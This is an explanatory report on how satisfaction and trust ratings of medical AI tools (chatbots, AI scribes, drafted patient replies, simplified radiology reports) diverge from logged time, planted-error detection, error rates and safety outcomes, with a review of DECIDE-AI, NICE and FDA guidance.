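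Adding more questions would not have helped much. The sliders for trust, trustworthiness and accuracy correlated at 0.87 to 0.93, so people gave nearly the same number for all three. Patients filling in a form may not distinguish these concepts as carefully as researchers do.

In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested more detailed warnings on 500 people. One group saw only a standard disclaimer. The others read cards about the risks of language models, in general or in healthcare, with or without an explanation of how the risks arise. The cards lowered trust in language models for health information by 0.45 standard deviations, and the health-specific ones lowered it further. But the cards did not make people more confident about deciding when to rely on AI.

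The cards lowered trust more among people who knew less about AI, who had started with more trust, so the difference between the groups narrowed. People who knew more about AI felt more confident about their decisions after reading the cards than similar people who saw only the disclaimer. People who don't much enjoy careful thinking felt less confident. This confidence is also an opinion, and people who feel sure about when to rely on AI can be wrong.

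A warning can lower trust without making it better calibrated. If a warning took half a point off every trust rating for GPT-3's answers, the averages would fall from 4.26 and 4.06 to 3.76 and 3.56, and the gap would still be 0.20. Fewer people would follow the advice, whether it was right or wrong. That could be helpful if the chatbot is often wrong, but harmful if it is nearly always right. Zhou, Tu and colleagues asked about trust in general, so their results can't show which kind of advice people would have ignored. To find out, researchers would have to show people both right and wrong answers, with and without the warning.

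### Mistakes that lay people catch

Lay people can catch a mistake when everyday knowledge is enough to spot it, as they did with the failing chatbot in the study by Scharowski and colleagues. In some of the conversations Bean and colleagues read, users steered the model away from its errors. One model recommended calling both an incomplete American phone number and Australia's emergency number, which would look odd to anyone in the UK.

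Some knowledge of the subject probably also helps people resist an AI's errors. Xu and colleagues compared people who misjudged both photographs that the AI got wrong with people who got at least one of them right. The second group had been more accurate without the AI, at 72.5% compared with 65.8%. But someone tossing a coin would get at least one of the two photographs right 75% of the time, so the comparison shows only roughly who can resist an AI's errors.

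In Huang's study, 77 of parents' 415 negative comments complained that an answer gave no practical next step or didn't indicate how urgent the problem was. One caregiver pointed out that vague guidance could keep a parent at home with a child who should already be in the emergency department. Parents can spot this safety problem without medical training, but they usually can't tell whether an answer gives the right warning signs.

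Questionnaires could ask patients about things they can check, such as whether the chatbot told them when to seek help, contradicted itself or got their medicines right. If a form also asks whether the advice was correct, it should offer "I don't know" as an answer.

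## Clinicians' ratings compared with their measured performance

Clinicians can often tell whether medical advice is right, so their ratings of a tool should be better evidence than patients' ratings, especially when they have enough time and information to check its output. When they rate a tool they use at work, they mostly report how the work feels, which can differ from what they did. In a 2025 experiment, 90% of physicians called AI-drafted messages trustworthy, although on average they had missed two thirds of the drafts that contained errors.

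### Time saved by AI scribes

An AI scribe listens to a visit and drafts the clinician's note. Electronic health records log how long clinicians spend on notes, so researchers can compare clinicians' ratings of a scribe with the time it saves.

*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a two-month trial at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) that randomly assigned 238 physicians to one of two scribes or to their usual way of writing notes.

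| Change compared with usual care | DAX Copilot | Nabla |
|---|---|---|
| Logged time writing notes | −1.7% (not significant) | −9.5% |
| Task load (0 to 400) | −39.9 | −31.7 |
| Work exhaustion (0 to 4) | −0.32 | −0.23 |
| Work environment, stress and burnout (10 to 50, higher is better) | +2.83 | +2.69 |

The ratings suggested that both scribes helped, DAX Copilot perhaps slightly more, but only Nabla saved a statistically significant amount of time. The trial doesn't prove that Nabla is faster, because DAX Copilot's true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a 9.4% saving to a 5.9% loss. Still, the ratings didn't indicate which scribe had the clearer time saving. Physicians used the scribes in only about a third of visits, which limited how much time either could save.

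Physicians can feel less burdened without saving time. Correcting a draft may be less tiring than writing a note from memory, even if it takes as long. But the physicians knew whether they had a scribe, so novelty or hope could have made their answers more favorable.

*A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) describes a trial of another scribe, Abridge, with 66 clinicians in Wisconsin. Three groups started using it at different times, in random order, so those still waiting served as the comparison. The share of clinicians with high work exhaustion was 56.1% without the scribe and 35.4% with it. Documentation time fell by 0.36 hours (about 22 minutes) a day, according to Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*. Professional fulfilment, the trial's other main outcome, did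 not rise significantly, so clinicians were not simply giving more positive answers to every question.

The effect on work outside clinic hours is less certain. After the researchers removed the top 3% of observations to deal with faulty outliers, the saving was about 11 minutes a day and no longer significant. Yet clinicians interviewed after the trial described such work as "rare". The researchers interviewed only ten of the 66 clinicians, seven of whom were very positive, so the ten may not have been typical.

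Ratings matched the logs more closely when the same people tried two products. In *Comparing ambient scribes* (Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues, 2026), 160 clinicians used two scribes one after the other, in random order, and 136 answered the surveys. Product B improved satisfaction with their workflow by 2.51 points on a 7-point scale, compared with 1.91 for product A. It also saved about three minutes more per day than product A. Few people would notice three minutes, so the clinicians may have preferred B for another reason, such as better notes. Burnout scores improved with both products, but the trial had no usual-care group for comparison.

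### Hours felt and minutes logged

The gap between perceived and logged time is clearest in a Hawaiian pilot of Abridge, which had no control group. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* (Harvey, Morita and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 79 clinicians before and after three months of use. The number who said they spent at least eight hours a week on records outside clinic hours fell from 25 to 6. In the logs, the 45 most frequent users spent 13.6 fewer minutes a day on notes. Their work outside clinic hours fell by only 3.6 minutes a day, or 18 minutes over a five-day week, which was not statistically significant.

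The survey covered everyone while the logs covered only frequent users, so the results are not directly comparable. But frequent users should have saved the most time, which makes the gap harder to attribute to the difference in samples. Harvey and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have misjudged the time, or that the scribe reduced their mental effort more than their working time. Ratings of mental demand fell from 12.3 to 6.6 out of 20, which fits the second explanation.

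Clinicians' ratings of their own ability to give patients undivided attention also rose during the pilot, from 3.5 to 4.1 out of 5. Among patients of the frequent users, the share who said the clinician had definitely listened carefully barely changed, from 92.6% to 93.2%. Either the clinicians overestimated the improvement, or the patients' ratings were already too high to show much of it.

Larger studies also find modest savings. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* describes a study by Rotenstein and colleagues of 8,581 clinicians at five American institutions. The 1,809 who adopted scribes saved 16 minutes of documentation per eight scheduled hours, relative to the others. Rebecca Mishuris, the study's senior author, said in Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in EHR Documentation Time* that such savings were unlikely to fully explain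 the drop in burnout found in earlier research. In *Ambient scribe in general practice*, observers who timed consultations directly found a saving of 42.7 seconds on documentation per consultation, but no change in total length.

Clinicians' ratings can also fail to reflect lost time. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* (Gong, Bang and Lee, 2026) reviews 21 studies, including one of AI that helps radiologists read prostate scans. In that study, reading time rose from 15.7 to 23.1 minutes per case, but the radiologists' workload ratings did not change significantly.

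Gong and colleagues combined three before-and-after studies and found that the odds of burnout roughly halved after clinicians started using AI scribes. But these clinicians were volunteers who adopted the tools early, and the odds at a new hospital could plausibly end up anywhere from 94% lower to nearly four times as high.

Whether to use ratings or logs depends on the decision. A hospital that wants to reduce exhaustion has to ask its clinicians, because a log can't measure how tired they feel. If it wants to fit more appointments into the day, it should use the logs.

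### Errors that clinicians notice

The UCLA physicians also rated how often the scribes' notes contained clinically significant inaccuracies. The averages were 2.7 for DAX Copilot and 2.8 for Nabla on a 5-point scale, which the researchers describe as "occasionally". There was one mild adverse event. The ratings don't measure how many inaccuracies the notes contained, because physicians could report only the ones they noticed.

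In Hawaii, clinicians rated the accuracy of 494 of the more than 25,600 notes the scribe wrote. They gave 86.6% of the rated notes a 4 or 5, and the average works out at 4.18. They rated 12 notes "not at all" accurate. Those could be the most dangerous notes in the pilot, or some clinicians may have misread the scale, since almost the same number of notes got the lowest rating for thoroughness (14) and for tone (13). Finding out would require comparing the 12 notes with recordings of the visits.

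Most physicians interviewed for *Implementation Evaluation of an AI Scribing Tool in the Ambulatory Setting* said they trusted their scribe but checked its notes. Others admitted they probably trusted it more than they should. One physician assumed the scribe was accurate even for visits in languages the physician didn't speak. That physician could sincerely report finding no errors in those notes without being able to check them against the conversation.

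### Physicians who missed planted errors

Researchers can measure how many errors clinicians miss by planting the errors themselves. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises one such experiment by Biro and colleagues (2025). Twenty primary care physicians received 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply they could edit before "sending". Four of the drafts contained a factual error or a harmful omission.

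On average, the physicians failed to fix 66.6% of the four faulty drafts. For each faulty draft, at least 13 of the 20 physicians missed the error, and only one physician fixed all four. Afterwards, 95% agreed that the drafts were helpful, 90% that they were trustworthy, 75% that they were safe and 70% that they were accurate. At least 17 of the 18 physicians who called the drafts trustworthy had missed at least one error.

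Physicians may have rated the drafts highly because they missed errors. Four of the 18 drafts were faulty, a rate of 22%, but a physician who misses two thirds of the faulty drafts notices only about 1.3, which makes the rate seem like 7%. A tool seems more accurate to people who check it less carefully, so the inattention that makes it dangerous can also raise its rating. The experiment couldn't test whether the most trusting physicians missed the most errors, because it was small and 18 of the 20 physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

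Even when clinicians edit an AI draft, the edits are weak evidence that they checked it, because a physician can soften the tone of a reply and leave a wrong instruction in it. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in pilot programmes nearly always had to edit AI drafts before sending them. It also found that measured time savings were inconsistent, although many clinicians felt less burdened.

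### Why other physicians resisted wrong advice

The physicians in Xu and colleagues' skin image experiment did much better. Columbia DBMI reports that the physicians' diagnostic accuracy held steady when the AI was wrong, even when it gave a convincing reason. Medical students, who have clinical knowledge but little experience, deferred to wrong advice more than the physicians did.

The physicians who saw the AI's suggestion before making their own judgment deferred to it more, particularly when it came with a written explanation. This could help explain the poor results with patient messages. An AI-drafted reply is useful because the physician doesn't have to write one first, so they always see the AI's version before forming their own.

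The tasks also differed. A physician can compare an AI's diagnosis of a mole directly with the photograph, but checking a drafted reply to a patient may require looking up test results or a list of medicines. If the draft leaves out a warning, there is no incorrect sentence for the physician to notice. Diagnosis also requires a decision on every case, while a physician can send a draft after a quick read.

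Part of the contrast comes from how the researchers measured success. "Held steady" means that wrong advice did not make the physicians less accurate than they were without it, but they could still have misdiagnosed many of the images. PcMED Project's summary of the message experiment gives no comparison with replies physicians wrote from scratch, which would also contain some mistakes. The two-thirds figure therefore measures how well physicians check drafts, and we can't tell from it whether patients would get worse replies with AI than without it.

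Hospitals could have physicians note the main points of their answer before they see the draft. That would probably catch more errors, but it would use up some of the time the draft was supposed to save. It would take less time to plant an occasional error in drafts during training and tell the physicians afterwards which ones they missed, which would give them some basis for their trust.

### How experts judge the quality of an answer

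Researchers usually ask experts to rate AI-written and human-written answers for accuracy, completeness and potential for harm, without telling them the source. The raters' knowledge of the subject matters. Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025) excluded 18 studies from *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* because the participants didn't know enough for the task, such as people without medical training who had to predict breast cancer.

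Clinicians can sometimes recognise AI's style even when the source is hidden. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a study by Kaur and colleagues in which 49 healthcare professionals judged 20 replies to patients, half written by GPT-3.5 and half by doctors. They recognised 73% of the AI's replies, but they also suspected AI in about half of the doctors' replies.

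Imperfect blinding is much better than none. Suppose experts take 0.4 points off any reply they believe AI wrote. If they knew every source, this bias would lower the AI's average by 0.4 and leave the doctors' average unchanged. With the guesses in that study, it would lower the AI's average by 0.29 and the doctors' by 0.20, reducing the AI's unfair disadvantage to 0.09 points.

Experts also disagree with each other, and the percentage of answers on which they agree can hide this. Suppose two experts each review 100 answers and flag five as unsafe, but have only one flagged answer in common. They agree on 92 of the 100, which sounds reassuring. But if each had flagged five at random, they would have agreed on about 90.5. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for chance:

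kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Agreement corrected for chance is (0.92 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905) = 0.16, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The experts agree that most answers are fine, but they don't agree on which ones are dangerous, and a hospital needs to know which ones are.

Averaging can hide a dangerous answer twice, first across raters and then across answers. If one of three experts spots a lethal dose and gives the answer a 1 while the others give it a 5, its average is 3.67, which is above the midpoint. If the chatbot's other 99 answers all score 5, its overall average is 4.99. A chatbot whose 100 answers are all safe but slightly incomplete might average 4.5 and look worse.

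The spread of the scores can show that some were low even when the average is high. Afshar and Baumann report quality scores for 7,966 clinical notes, apparently given by a language model. Accuracy averaged 4.44 out of 5, with a standard deviation of 0.93. If every note had scored between 4 and 5, the standard deviation could not exceed 0.5. With this average and standard deviation, at least 5% of the notes, about 400, must have scored below 4. A clinician would need to read those notes to find out whether the problems were trivial.

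It is safer to ask experts directly whether each answer could cause harm, count every answer that any of them flags, and have them discuss those answers. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* describes a study in which physicians checked ChatGPT's answers specifically for harmful advice and found a small number that contained it. Another approach is to compare AI drafts with doctors' replies. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that a team built a tool for this and analysed 146,000 conversations between patients and their physicians. The draft can't have influenced a doctor who replied without seeing it, but the doctor may have made mistakes too.

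### Simplified radiology reports

*Large language models for simplifying radiology reports* (Alabed, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies in which language models rewrote radiologists' reports in plain language. It covers both patients' and clinicians' ratings and counts of errors. In total, 387 lay people and 121 clinicians assessed the rewritten reports.

| What the studies measured | Result | Studies |
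|---|---|---|
| Lay people: original report is understandable | 2.16 out of 5 | 11 |
| Lay people: simplified report is understandable | 4.04 | 14 |
| Clinicians: simplified report is accurate | 4.45 | 27 |
| Clinicians: it is complete | 4.53 | 14 |
| Clinicians: it is suitable to release to patients | 3.93 | 3 |
| Clinicians: it has no potential for harm | 3.79 | 6 |
| Reports with any error | 7.2% | 13 |
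| Reports with a clinically significant error | 0.9% | 2 |

The lay ratings are good evidence that people find the simplified reports much easier to read, but they can't show whether people understood their scan results. Alabed and colleagues recommend testing understanding with questions about the report's content.

Clinicians gave lower scores for safety than for accuracy. A report can be accurate and still frighten someone who reads it alone, or leave out an important detail. The size of the gap is uncertain because the few studies that asked about harm covered only 122 reports, compared with 11,400 for accuracy, and their average scores ranged from 2.50 to 4.86.

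The average accuracy rating is also nearly useless for estimating how many reports contain a serious error. If such an error lowers a report's rating from 5 to 1, an error rate of 0.9% would lower the average by about 0.04 points, and tripling the rate would lower it by only another 0.07. Nobody would notice a change that small, because the average of 4.45 could plausibly be anywhere from 4.27 to 4.63. At a hospital that releases 100,000 simplified reports a year, tripling the rate would raise the number with a serious error from 900 to 2,700.

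The error rates are also uncertain. The serious-error rate comes from two studies, which found 38 in 4,037 reports. The 7.2% rate for errors of any kind is higher than the simple proportion (353 of 7,774, or 4.5%) because the pooling method gives small studies more weight. Most of the studies used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, which are now old. Clinicians rated GPT-4 as more accurate than GPT-3.5 (4.77 compared with 4.09), and newer models probably make fewer mistakes still.

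Clinicians' ratings therefore cover correctness and possible harm, which patients usually can't judge. These ratings are most useful when clinicians compare the simplified report with the original and record each error they find. A doctor who approves reports between appointments has less time to check for errors, and Alabed and colleagues doubt that most radiology departments could manage the extra work. None of the 38 studies tested simplified reports in routine care, so neither patients' nor clinicians' ratings can show whether people who read one were more likely to go for the follow-up scan they needed.

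## What ratings can and cannot show about safety

Average ratings hide rare harms, as they did with the simplified radiology reports. This is true even when every affected patient notices the harm. Suppose an assistant has an average rating of 4.82 out of 5, with a standard deviation of 0.45, and harms one patient in 1,000. If each of those patients rated it 1, the average would fall by about 0.004. A study would need over 200,000 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that drop. Counting the harms directly takes far fewer patients, though still many more than a pilot enrols.

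### What a pilot without failures can rule out

Suppose a harm occurs in a fraction p of conversations. The chance that n conversations all avoid it is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still plausible after n conversations without the harm, researchers usually look for the rate at which such a run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When p is small, the solution is close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

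| Uses with no event | Quick limit (3/n) | Exact 95% upper limit | Events in 10,000 uses at the exact limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 20% | 18.1% | 1,810 |
| 32 | 9.4% | 8.9% | 890 |
| 55 | 5.5% | 5.3% | 530 |
| 300 | 1% | 0.99% | 99 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.10% | 10 |

The voice assistant ED GOAL-AI had four technical failures in its first 23 conversations and none after the repair. At most 32 full conversations followed the repair, but the exact number is unclear because Rahman and colleagues don't say when two others ended early for non-technical reasons. The repair almost certainly helped, because at the earlier failure rate, the chance of 32 conversations without a failure would have been about 0.2%. But 32 conversations without a failure are also compatible with a remaining failure rate of about 9%.

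One of the four failures was a hallucination, a rate of 1.8% across 55 conversations. The exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.05% to 9.7%, so a hospital system that held 10,000 such conversations a year could expect anywhere from five to 970 hallucinations. This range covers only hallucinations that somebody noticed, because the study's outcome measures did not include a check of every transcript.

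To show that a harm occurs in fewer than one use in 1,000, researchers need about 3,000 uses in which it never occurs. If they see it once, they need about 4,750 uses, and if they see it twice, about 6,300. No bedside pilot could be that large, so it would be unreasonable to expect it of Rahman and colleagues. If a harm did occur once in 1,000 conversations, a pilot with 55 patients would have about a 95% chance of missing it. Developers can run thousands of simulated conversations before they involve patients, but the upper limit they establish on the rate of harm then applies to simulated patients, who may not cry, mumble or change the subject as real ones do.

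The rule of three also assumes that reviewers notice every event. In the experiment with draft messages, physicians missed two thirds of the planted errors. If reviewers catch only one harm in three, a harm rate as high as about three in 1,000 is still plausible after 3,000 reviews that find nothing. After a software update, researchers have to restart the count for any harm the update could affect.

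### Harms that patients can't put on the form

Patients can't report an error they don't recognise, and the experiments with wrong medical advice suggest they often don't recognise one. Omissions are even harder to spot. If a chatbot never asks the man with the sore throat whether he can swallow his own saliva, he has no reason to think a question is missing.

Other harms happen after the survey. Emergency department patients rated ED GOAL-AI right after a five-minute conversation about care they might need weeks or months later. If a false statement about a diagnosis influenced a patient's later decision to refuse treatment, the survey could not have recorded it. Patients who are seriously harmed may also be too ill to answer a follow-up questionnaire.

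In one trial, a relationship chatbot received high ratings but failed to check whether users were safe when their remarks called for it. *The efficacy, feasibility, and technical outcomes of a GPT-4o-based chatbot Amanda* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2025) reports that 130 people discussed a problem in their relationship with Amanda, which was instructed to act as a psychotherapist. The researchers read every transcript and found three conversations with a remark that should have led Amanda to check whether the person was safe. Amanda explored the problem with a woman who was sad and crying a lot, and suggested therapy. It did not do so with a person who described severe anxiety and low self-esteem, or with one who felt like "just giving up".

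Amanda's users rated its usability at 4.19 out of 5 and its supportive tone at 4.46. None of the 33 items about usability and therapeutic skills covered whether it had checked on anyone's safety. The researchers' own general scores would not have revealed the two omissions either, since they gave Amanda full marks for empathy in every conversation. They found the omissions through a separate code for safety concerns.

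A possible safety concern arose in three of Amanda's 130 conversations, and Amanda missed it in two. That is 1.5% of all conversations, but two-thirds of those where a concern arose. With only three cases, the true share of missed concerns could be anywhere from 9% to 99%. The trial also excluded people who reported suicidal thoughts or domestic violence, so safety concerns would arise more often in a service open to everyone. Vowels and colleagues conclude that no participant was in danger, but note that Amanda had no information about the screening.

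### Satisfaction and the quality of care

Researchers studied the link between patient satisfaction and quality of care long before medical chatbots existed, and their results seem to conflict. *Patients' Global Ratings of Their Health Care Are Not Associated with the Technical Quality of Their Care* (Chang, Hays and colleagues, 2006) covered 236 vulnerable older patients in the United States. It compared each patient's overall rating with how often they had received the care experts recommended for their conditions, judged mostly from medical records. The two were not significantly related, but patients whose doctors communicated better gave higher ratings.

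*The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012) used survey data from nearly 52,000 American adults. The most satisfied quarter had more hospital admissions and higher drug spending than the least satisfied quarter. In the part of the sample with data on deaths, their death rate was also 26% higher, with a plausible range of 5% to 53%. The researchers adjusted for health, but may not have fully accounted for seriously ill people seeing their doctors more often and coming to like them. The study is therefore weak evidence that satisfying patients harms them, but better evidence that satisfaction is a poor substitute for measuring outcomes.

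Doyle, Lennox and Bell (2013) reached a more favourable conclusion in *A systematic review of evidence on the links between patient experience and clinical safety and effectiveness*. Across 55 studies, they found consistently positive associations between patients' experience and both safety and effectiveness.

The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Patient experience includes what happened, such as whether a nurse explained a new medicine, while satisfaction is how the patient felt about it. A patient who reports that nobody explained the medicine is describing a possible cause of harm. Well-run hospitals may also communicate better and make fewer mistakes, so hospitals with better ratings could be safer even if patients could not recognise a single mistake.

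The same could be true of chatbots, since a better model may be both more pleasant and more accurate. A hospital that knew nothing else about two chatbots might then do slightly better by choosing the one with higher ratings. But it could not use the ratings to find conversations in which either chatbot gave dangerous advice.

### High ratings and trial results

The Amanda trial also tested whether a well-liked chatbot helped people more than a simpler exercise. Vowels and colleagues randomly assigned another 128 people to a writing task in which they described a recent disagreement and reconsidered it from a neutral person's point of view. Both activities were meant to take about 20 to 30 minutes. The table compares average scores before the activity and two weeks later.

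| Outcome | Amanda | Writing task |
|---|---|---|
| Distress about the problem (lower is better) | 3.92 → 3.20 | 3.50 → 2.82 |
| Communication about the problem | 4.63 → 5.30 | 4.62 → 5.33 |
| Relationship satisfaction | 15.89 → 16.46 | 16.58 → 16.95 |
| Individual well-being | 4.08 → 4.30 | 4.14 → 4.32 |

The researchers had predicted that Amanda would help more than a set of writing prompts, but the two groups improved by similar amounts on nearly every outcome. Right after the session, Amanda's users reported less of an unhelpful pattern in which one partner presses to talk and the other withdraws, but this difference was no longer significant two weeks later. Users rated their working relationship with Amanda at 4.75 out of 6, yet they improved about as much as people given the prompts, who had nothing to form a relationship with.

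Vowels and colleagues describe both activities as effective. The trial can't establish that, because everyone did one or the other and some problems ease within two weeks anyway. They also left out people who stopped talking to Amanda or could not start, so both the ratings and the outcomes miss some of the people Amanda served worst.

Therapy chatbots with more moderate ratings have done better against their comparison groups. *Efficacy, User Engagement, and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Oriented Psychological Chatbots* (Gong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) combined 29 randomised trials with 5,686 participants. Chatbots reduced depression symptoms by 0.55 standard deviations more than the comparison conditions did, and anxiety symptoms by 0.26. In the five trials that measured overall satisfaction on a 5-point scale, the average was 3.72.

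This doesn't mean that less popular chatbots work better. Amanda's users had a single session and were mostly content with their relationships, while people in the other trials had symptoms and used a chatbot for one to 16 weeks. The trials also used different questionnaires. Testing whether satisfaction predicts benefit would require comparable ratings from many trials, but only nine of the 29 measured satisfaction, and their measures were too different to combine.

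Gong, Yao and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence for the benefit as low or very low, partly because participants usually knew whether they had the chatbot. They estimate that the effect on depression in a new setting could range from a very large benefit to a slight disadvantage. The later effect on anxiety was not statistically significant. Most of the chatbots followed fixed rules or used narrowly trained AI, so these results may not apply to current language models.

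Ratings also exclude people who drop out, an average of 22% of participants. The review linked exceptionally high dropout to inaccurate or irrelevant replies.

Average symptom scores, like average ratings, can hide harm. If 95 of 100 patients improve by 5 points on a depression questionnaire and five get worse by 10, the average improvement is still 4.25 points. A trial therefore needs to report how many patients in each group got worse, as well as the average change.

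### What patients can tell researchers about safety

Patients can answer some safety questions better than anyone else. They know whether a conversation upset them, whether it took more effort than they could spare and whether they would use the tool again. Refusals are also useful evidence, because even an accurate tool can't help patients who won't use it.

Distress matters most for safety because it can be a harm in itself. Rahman and colleagues let distressed patients stop, but none of the four acceptability items covered distress. Some patients cried, but crying during a conversation about dying is not necessarily a sign of harm. Asking patients whether they were more upset than they had expected, and asking again the next day, would help distinguish a painful but worthwhile conversation from a damaging one.

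Reviewers can also use low ratings to find conversations that need attention. In a hypothetical example, a chatbot holds 1,000 conversations, and ten contain a harmful mistake.

| | Harmful mistake | No harmful mistake | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated 1 to 3 | 4 | 46 | 50 |
| Rated 4 or 5 | 6 | 944 | 950 |

Reviewers would find four mistakes in the 50 conversations with low ratings, compared with an average of 0.5 in 50 conversations chosen at random, so low ratings make the search much more efficient. But six of the ten mistakes are in conversations with high ratings, so reviewers also need to read a random sample of those. A hospital that investigated only low-rated conversations would estimate the number of harmful mistakes at four instead of ten.

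### What to collect alongside ratings

The most useful addition to a pilot is a transcript audit that grades each problem by severity. ED GOAL-AI counted a repeated question and an invented diagnosis as one technical failure each. A severity scale could run from no effect, through distress or delay, to temporary and then lasting harm. Reviewers would also need a list of what the tool should have said or asked, because without one they are likely to miss omissions. In the Amanda trial, a second researcher coded a third of the transcripts so the team could measure how often the two agreed. For rare and serious problems, having two people read every transcript would be safer.

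Researchers also need stopping rules. ED GOAL-AI had one for individual conversations, but a study can also have one for pausing enrolment. If the team had decided to pause after the second technical failure, then at the early failure rate of four in 23 it would have paused after about 12 conversations on average. If the true failure rate had been only 1%, the same rule would have had about a 10% chance of needlessly pausing the 55-patient study. An invented diagnosis is serious enough to justify a pause after the first case.

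Incident reports cover what happens after the transcript ends, so staff and patients need a way to file them for weeks or months afterwards. A useful report includes what the tool said, what the patient or clinician then did, and what happened to the patient. The number of reports is only a minimum count of incidents, since people can't report a problem they haven't linked to the tool.

Because some failures are too rare or too dangerous to wait for, testers can ask an assistant like ED GOAL-AI hundreds of times before a pilot, in different words, whether a symptom means cancer, and count how often it breaks its rule against diagnosis. Three hundred attempts without a failure would put the rate below about 1% for questions of that kind. For a tool that gives advice, researchers can measure how many people follow wrong recommendations, as in the skin image experiment, and correct the advice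 before participants leave.

The clinical outcomes to measure depend on the tool's purpose. For a sore throat chatbot, researchers could count the patients who needed emergency treatment within a week of being told to stay at home. For ED GOAL-AI, they could check whether patients' later care matched the wishes they had expressed. Both studies would need a comparison group, because some patients need emergency treatment or get unwanted care even without AI.

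### What DECIDE-AI, NICE and the FDA ask for

Existing guidance treats users' opinions and safety as separate matters. *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022) presents DECIDE-AI, a checklist that 151 experts helped to develop for early, small studies in which AI supports real clinical decisions. Researchers should explain how they defined and looked for significant errors, and report how often each error occurred, its apparent cause, whether they could correct it and how it might affect patient care. They should also report any harm, including indirect harm.

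The checklist may not strictly apply to ED GOAL-AI, which doesn't recommend treatment, but it is a useful standard. Rahman and colleagues report the number and causes of the technical failures and when the repair took place, but not how the invented diagnosis affected the patient who heard it.

User ratings fit under DECIDE-AI's item on usability, and the checklist has no item on acceptability. Vasey and colleagues considered trust important because it influences how much a tool affects decisions, but they left it out because there was no commonly accepted way to measure it in clinical AI. They also warn that following the checklist doesn't guarantee that a study is sound. *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy*, a review of cancer treatment, recommends DECIDE-AI for early studies. It also recommends recording how clinicians review, override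 or act on an AI's advice, which is more informative about safety than asking whether they trust it.

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the National Health Service in England on which treatments and technologies to use. NICE's *Evidence standards framework for digital health technologies* (2018), last updated in 2022, has 21 voluntary standards. Safety is the first and acceptability to users is the second, so meeting one doesn't satisfy the other. Standard 14 requires evidence of effectiveness for higher-risk tools. A chatbot used to decide who needs a doctor would probably count as higher-risk, because it uses a patient's symptoms to guide access to care. For tools that treat a condition, NICE asks for at least one high-quality study of outcomes and adds that acceptability measures "may also be useful".

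NICE has a shorter list of 16 standards for tools that enter a programme to collect more evidence. It keeps acceptability and safety but drops effectiveness, which may not yet have been shown at that stage. Good ratings could therefore help a company get its tool into such a programme, but they would not show that the tool works.

NICE's newer manual for assessing health technology (NICE, 2025) takes a similar approach. NICE can recommend a promising tool for early use while researchers collect the missing evidence, normally within three years, provided the tool already has regulatory approval. A committee takes users' views into account when it considers whether the tool could meet a real need. It considers separately whether the NHS can manage the risks, for example through special safety monitoring. *LEARNING WHILE USING* (2026), a conference abstract about this process, describes the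 central question as whether the remaining uncertainty "can be safely contained".

Companies often lack evidence of effectiveness. According to *NICE EVALUATIONS OF AI AND DIGITAL TECHNOLOGIES* (2026), another conference abstract, this was the most common gap that NICE classed as essential, at 56%. The studies either had not compared the tool with standard care or had not lasted long enough, and more satisfaction surveys would not fix either problem.

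The NHS's entry form for digital products, the Digital Technology Assessment Criteria, has separate sections on clinical safety and on usability and accessibility. HTN's *Digital Technology Assessment Criteria refreshed to create “simpler, more trusted pathway”* (2026) reports that a version with fewer questions replaced it in April 2026. Suppliers still name a clinical safety officer, but the officer no longer has to take NHS Digital's training.

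Whether the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device depends largely on the software's intended use. Under the FDA's rules for studies of unapproved devices, investigators must report unexpected serious harms linked to a device within ten working days. If the sponsor finds that such a harm presents an unreasonable risk, it must stop the affected parts of the study. Both duties apply even when the device's average rating is high.

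The FDA's 2016 guidance on human factors also prioritises behaviour over opinion. It advises manufacturers to watch representative users perform tasks where a mistake could cause serious harm, then interview them about errors and near misses. The guidance suggests testing at least 15 people from each distinct user group. That is enough to find common design problems, but if all 15 complete a task safely, the true error rate could still be as high as 18%.
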